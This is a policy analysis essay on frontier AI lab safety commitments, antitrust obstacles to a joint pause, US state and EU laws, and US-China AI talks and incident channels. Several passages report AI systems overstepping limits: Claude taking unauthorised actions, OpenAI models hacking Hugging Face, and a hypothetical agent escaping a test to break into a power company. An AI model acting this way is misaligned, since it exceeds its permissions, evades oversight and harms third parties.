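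In November, on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's three charges, which are that Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves while selling investors on that prospect, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

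The policy's text shows that the charge about pausing is correct. But the statement goes too far in saying Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, since Anthropic announced the change, published its reasons and keeps the old versions online. The signatories also disagree about what should happen instead. They include Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

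The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gave a better account of the problem earlier in the year. It described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments further.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's two main American rivals had already made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other lab. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. Google wrote that whether it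 adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but it set no procedure for deciding.

A conditional promise can also raise standards. In its new policy, Anthropic promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. It makes a similar promise that applies only while it has a clear lead.

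Neither clause covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it looks like the most likely one. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. To keep a promise to match careful rivals, Anthropic also needs evidence of what they do in private, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

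### How the labs score

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to name the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic signed, and its February change is hard to reconcile with that last promise.

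In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (late 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Few companies had said at what level of capability they would pause development.

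That study graded documents, so a lab could score well and then ignore its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) came closer to measuring conduct, by comparing what 16 companies had publicly disclosed with eight promises made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The method counts only public evidence, so some of those companies may have had good security that they kept secret.

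The most recent safety grades for AI companies come from outside experts recruited by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and isn't a neutral judge. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. By Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers.

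Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. Customers can add these controls, but a malicious user of the same weights can leave them out.

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed these bans and sought defence work.

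### Asking for a joint pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors without human help, known in the field as full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", a weaker request than the call for a pause that Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after publishing the essay.

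*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a conditional offer from the essay. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The day before, OpenAI had taken a different position, that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

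In July, more than 1,200 of the labs' staff signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to develop ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic then chose on its own to pause some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until they met set targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One critic told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

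In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step, common limits among labs in democracies, and the third, coordination with authoritarian states, depended on others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic was winning the race.

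At the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

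Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period for each generation absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. The six-week delay is more substantial, at nearly half the three-month lag between the best open-weight model and the closed frontier. But outsiders can't easily verify a delay, because Anthropic never published the training schedule it would be measured against.

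Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with the June essay. He still wants a slowdown, and wants the law to impose it on everyone.

### What competition law allows

Labs already cooperate on safety in ways that cause little legal trouble. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak, for example, helps every member without restricting what any of them can sell.

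A joint slowdown is different because it limits what competitors produce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead shows that the legal risk grows as the commitment gets stronger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. Labs have a better defence if each signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, than if they sign with one another. Even with an auditor, though, one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product.

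The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement under antitrust law. Safety may not be an excuse, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company that loses can owe three times the damages.

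Within days of Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal Washington Monthly, shares the suspicion and calls the request a ruse.

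A broad antitrust exemption could shelter ordinary collusion between some of the richest companies in the world, and the labs may not need one for most safety work. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes with varying degrees of protection. For a binding pause, Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, because developers would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

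### What the law adds

No American state has passed such a statute. Lawmakers have instead taken the labs' voluntary frameworks and made parts of them compulsory.

| Law | Dates | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
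| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable |

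The trade publication The Paypers described New York's terms in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. The audits matter because California and New York otherwise rely heavily on companies' reports about themselves.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legally binding framework.

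The state penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns about every eight minutes at its current annualised revenue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine alone wouldn't deter a lab that expects to gain weeks on its rivals by skipping a safeguard, though the lab might worry about lawsuits or bad publicity.

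European law has more force. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would approach $2 billion. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any company that sells a model it covers in the EU, and following the code is the easiest way to show compliance. The code's signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise is close to the commitment to halt that Anthropic removed from its own policy, and it still applies when a rival is careless. But the signatories write their own criteria for "acceptable", so the promise's effect depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to challenge those criteria.

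Congress could still weaken the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Amodei now says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But when a draft federal bill that his company, Anthropic, had shared with congressional offices leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it conceded too much for an opening offer. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wants, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language.

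## What have governments agreed with each other so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Larger groups of countries have signed several declarations and one treaty. None of these agreements limits how capable AI systems may be.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is an agreed limit, though an unverified one. It probably changed little, because the United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022 and neither country is known to have planned to hand that decision to AI.

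In mid-2026 the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks had lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks without support from any institution that had the skill to test frontier models or the authority to act on the results.

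Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. Former American officials argued in July that Washington would also learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from the talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing reason to be careful about what it discloses.

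The first exchange came in September during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Trump's speech to the United Nations the same week, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

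Putting AI into the trade talks places it under Bessent, who has the presidential backing that the Geneva negotiators' successors would have needed. But the Treasury has little experience with AI, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

### One agreement in two texts

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two passages on AI together.

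| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

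The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't include this agreement and still uses the term "AI". The difference is mostly a matter of wording, but it could cause confusion in an emergency. A Chinese official who takes "super intelligence" in its ordinary sense might think an "SI incident" involves a system far beyond human ability, when the Americans mean an incident involving any AI.

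Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. For now the two countries are only talking, which is the lowest level of cooperation. They would move up to sharing information once they started using the channel.

American officials did not want the agreement with China to go further. On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi, standing next to Trump, said AI must always remain under human control.

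Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more detail. They told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that September had left very little time and that specific issues would wait until November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists questions for that meeting, including what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The last question is the most ambitious, because a penalty for not reporting would make a voluntary warning system mandatory.

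### What the leaders said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump called them "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

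The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

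Bessent's words leave the scope of the Shenzhen understanding unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would affect drones that choose their own targets, but the second would hardly affect anything, since no government is known to start major operations without a human decision. In February, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for such weapons. Until the two governments publish a text, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima one, which at least specified the decision it covered.

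The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, although Xi had made looser controls one of his main requests in September. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. On the same day as the new rules, China's foreign ministry criticised an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, said AI should not become a matter of ideological lines and closed circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

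It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said the governments were beginning talks on how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the session was still due. In his remarks after Shenzhen, as AsiaOne reports them, Bessent described what the presidents agreed but did not mention a separate meeting of officials. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

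### Declarations, panels and one treaty

Other countries have built a larger set of institutions, but most of them only provide for discussion.

| | Members | Binding? | Output so far | Form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration; about 90 countries and organisations endorsed the latest | No | Declarations, company pledges, an international scientific report | Talk |
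| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | No | A mandate for yearly reports on the evidence | Shared information |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No | First session in July 2026 | Talk |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the US, the UK and the EU | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Duties on human rights and a method for assessing risks | Agreed rules, but no cap on capability |
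| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | No | Joint tests of AI models | Joint testing |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch | No known limits on AI | Launched in July 2026 | Talk |

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China and about 60 others accepted. A year later in New Delhi, both joined a declaration that focuses more on access to AI and its economic benefits. The summits have gained signatories but paid less attention to catastrophic risk.

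The UN's scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI but may not prescribe policy. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States objected to the UN having any role at all, so choosing different experts would be hard-pressed to resolve the objection.

Safe and trustworthy AI was only one of four themes at the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July. The others were the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, and human rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). That agenda suits the many governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN forum as advancing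 and company leaders as taking a larger part in such meetings.

Company leaders have asked governments for more than governments have offered. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that states should start with promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they could next build ways to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Bessent has instead started with the alerts, which require less trust.

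The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first AI treaty meant to bind the states that join. It takes effect once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it. China hasn't signed it. States that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. But the convention excludes national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security and choose how to regulate private companies. It also wouldn't prevent a frontier lab that complies with it from training a model that nobody can control.

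The testing institutes have gone furthest in practice. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and six other members founded their network in November 2024, and they have since tested models together to see whether their results are comparable. The work is slow and technical, but any later agreement with a capability threshold would depend on it, because the parties would have to agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent to a testing institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions, and Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models.

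China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in 2025 and launched it in July 2026 with no major Western democracy as a member. Roytburg describes its appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". For these members, cooperation means getting access to AI, and a ceiling on compute would look to many of them like another chip embargo.

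### What Chinese officials write about loss of control

Chinese official texts used to mention loss of control over AI only briefly, as a distant prospect. In October 2023, Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative stated the general principle that AI should stay under human control. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 listed uncontrollable AI among possible future dangers. The revised version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

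Chinese statements on AI became more urgent in 2026. In its agenda for the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian treated a model's escape as something governments should expect and must report promptly. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that on 3 November the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative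 outlet.

Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the party leadership thought it absurd, so the essay is some evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, though it doesn't set policy. Beijing also has a diplomatic motive for such warnings, since they let it present itself as the responsible power while Washington rejects global rules. Scott Singer of Carnegie told ThePrint that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

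China's treatment of its own labs is better evidence of its priorities, but that evidence is mixed so far. The day after China's planning agency promised stricter standards, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open-weight model.

### What an incident channel can and cannot do

If an American lab's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might conclude that the US government was behind it. In a quick call, Washington could explain what had happened and help the Chinese stop the agent. The scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

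Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals and theft by third parties. Both sides would use it voluntarily and often so that it still works in an emergency. They would handle attacks attributed to either state through other channels. That would keep routine warnings from turning into accusations, but officials often won't know in the first hours whether a state is responsible.

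In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information in quiet periods and review incidents. They model it on the talks in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. They argue that such talks have lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides gained something. But military channels have also failed when leaders were angry. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

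A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame a runaway model, and the other side would have no quick way to check. The channel doesn't give either country a way to recall open weights once someone has misused them, and it doesn't oblige either to slow down. However, using it could build up a shared record of incidents, which would give later negotiators real events to discuss rather than hypothetical dangers.

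EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the US-China alert channel or what would follow an alert. Of the obvious US candidates, the Commerce Department's testing centre understands the models but can't give labs orders, while the NSA has more authority but is an awkward partner for Chinese officials because it spies on them.

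Both governments also depend on labs to tell them about incidents. U.S. state laws give labs days to report a critical incident, and those reports go to state officials. Unless a lab chooses to tell Washington sooner, the warning could reach Beijing after Chinese investigators have drawn their own conclusions.

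## Why do some analysts think global cooperation is impossible?

Policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025) that governments were very unlikely to agree on meaningful limits before powerful AI systems arrived, because the states that matter don't want such limits and couldn't negotiate them in time. He took a harder line in January 2026, writing in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." Two months later, Wilkinson and colleagues called binding coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible under present conditions in their Chatham House paper.

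### Too little to gain

Leicht concludes that Washington needs little from other countries on AI because it can regulate most of the leading labs at home. The things it does want from them, such as intelligence, manufacturing and military bases, are unrelated to AI. He says less about China and admits he is no expert on its internal politics, but he argues that a scheme led by Beijing would fail without Washington because other governments would fear losing access to American chips and models. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States and China each hope for an advantage the other could never match, and each fears the other will gain it first.

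The United States isn't offering the obvious bargain either, which would be to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments. At the Geneva talks in 2024, American technical experts came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie advises Washington to keep rejecting any such trade. There are good reasons for that advice, but it leaves American negotiators unable to offer what Beijing most wants.

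Still, Leicht's argument assumes that the United States can deal with AI's dangers at home, but American law could not stop Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. A country in the lead can also use an agreement to keep its lead. War on the Rocks points out that American leaders have favoured arms control when they expected it to give them an advantage. In 1955, President Eisenhower made his Open Skies proposal, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory. The Soviets refused because they could see that the flights would give the Americans a great deal of intelligence while the Soviet Union depended on hiding its weakness.

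In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a gain that both sides could share. He argues that China has rational grounds to fear America's lead in AI and might respond by asserting control over trade through the Taiwan Strait, which would give it a hold on TSMC's chip factories. An agreement that made the lead less frightening would lower that risk for everyone. Ferguson is guessing about Beijing's intentions, as he more or less admits, but a war over Taiwan would be so damaging that even a modest reduction in its likelihood would benefit Washington. Leicht fairly described what the two governments wanted in 2025, but did not show that they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

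### Inspectors would see too much

The argument about verification is harder to answer and much older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely make arms control deals, when they should prefer one that leaves them equally strong for less money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

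Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they build a model of it in which one state might arm in secret and another might punish it. For a deal to hold, cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

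Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves compared with its collapse. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the weight the states give to the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

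As an invented example that ignores δ, suppose a secret programme costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and would bring a gain of 60, while the deal saves 10. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 44%. If the gain rises to 90, that threshold rises to about 78%. A more decisive weapon therefore requires closer inspection.

Inspection also has an upper limit. If it reveals so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or race ahead than to keep the deal, the other state won't let inspectors in. A deal is possible only if the least inspection that deters cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this upper limit, some deal would always be possible, even over a devastating weapon that a cheat could build quickly.

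Iraq shows how the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets can undermine inspections. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They first considered inspections "anytime, anywhere", but both came to see these as too revealing. The Americans eventually devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

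Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can block a deal but not how often it does. However, their three settings cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

AI looks bad on this measure because satellites can find a large data centre but can't easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The great powers had the same trouble with aircraft in the 1920s, when a factory for airliners could switch to making bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider problem that states want to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to get close to the model's weights, which are the data centre's most valuable secret. A spy who copied the weights would have the model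 without needing to build it, unlike a spy who photographed a missile.

The model may even overstate the chances of cooperation on AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a secret programme succeeds, because the cheating government wants to use its new weapon as leverage in bargaining. A government that secretly trained a far stronger AI might keep quiet and use it to extend its lead.

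Leicht grants that engineers have made progress on ways to check compliance, but he doubts that suspicious governments would trust these methods. The best reply is the missile-factory sensor, which checked one agreed fact and revealed little else, but governments would have to trust an AI equivalent before they made a deal. Leicht's doubt is the strongest of these arguments against verified limits on training, though it doesn't apply to agreements that need no inspectors, such as a promise to report accidents.

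### Governments that don't agree on what AI is

As evidence that governments underrated AI, Leicht cited their reaction to a plan the Biden administration issued in its last days to sort countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The plan split the European Union between the top two tiers and left India out of the top tier. He wrote that governments that understood AI's importance would have answered with threats, counter-offers and top-level meetings.

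This is weaker evidence than it looks. The European Commission did object publicly, and the Trump administration scrapped the plan that May, so governments that waited lost nothing. But Wilkinson and colleagues reported a similar lack of awareness among diplomats a year later. This matters for bargaining because a government that thinks AI is a minor industry won't give up much to limit it or put much effort into negotiating.

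Leicht also thought a wake-up call was becoming less likely because the world was getting used to AI progress, but he was wrong about that. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* found that the reaction to Claude Mythos had created a rare opportunity for international policy, with alarmed politicians, a visible threat and companies willing to help.

But two governments that agree AI is decisive won't necessarily cooperate, and can race harder because of that belief. Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks with China. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in an interview that Ferguson quotes.

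### Treaties are slow

AI changes faster than diplomats work. Leicht also expects governments to go through several awakenings about AI, each of which will change what they want from an agreement. If negotiators spend two years on deepfakes and copyright, and their presidents then discover that AI is a weapon, the compromises they reached will matter little. More senior people will take over, and they will have no reason to trust bargains that their juniors struck for other purposes.

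He saw this happen to the EU's AI Act. It began as technical consumer-protection law, but when chatbots became famous halfway through the legislative process, governments reopened debate over its structure and it nearly failed. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the rules on general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. The Act still passed, and those rules survived in a form that now lets the Commission fine a frontier lab.

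Negotiators can also plan for an agreement to become outdated. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so repeatedly. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes relying on networks of governments and expert bodies, arguing that only this form of international cooperation can keep up with AI. Such networks can update a test quickly, but they can't order a lab to stop.

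AI is advancing too fast for a treaty to fix today's danger thresholds in its text. A treaty could fix the obligations and let a technical body set the thresholds, if the treaty's members trusted that body.

### Weak institutions, strong companies

No existing international body looks ready to coordinate AI policy. The UN can't override a major power, and because it usually decides by consensus, its agreements are limited to what the least willing member accepts. The United States has left or undermined several international organisations, while China builds its own. Wilkinson and colleagues also point to a loss of shared facts. Governments distrust each other's experts, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold their evidence.

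These analysts point to the spending gap between companies and regulators. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its testing institute £100 million for its first two years.

The comparison is a little misleading, because an inspector doesn't have to outspend the industry it inspects. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees civil nuclear facilities around the world on a regular budget of less than half a billion euros a year. It has a legal right of access and a settled way to account for nuclear material, and AI regulators have no equivalent of either.

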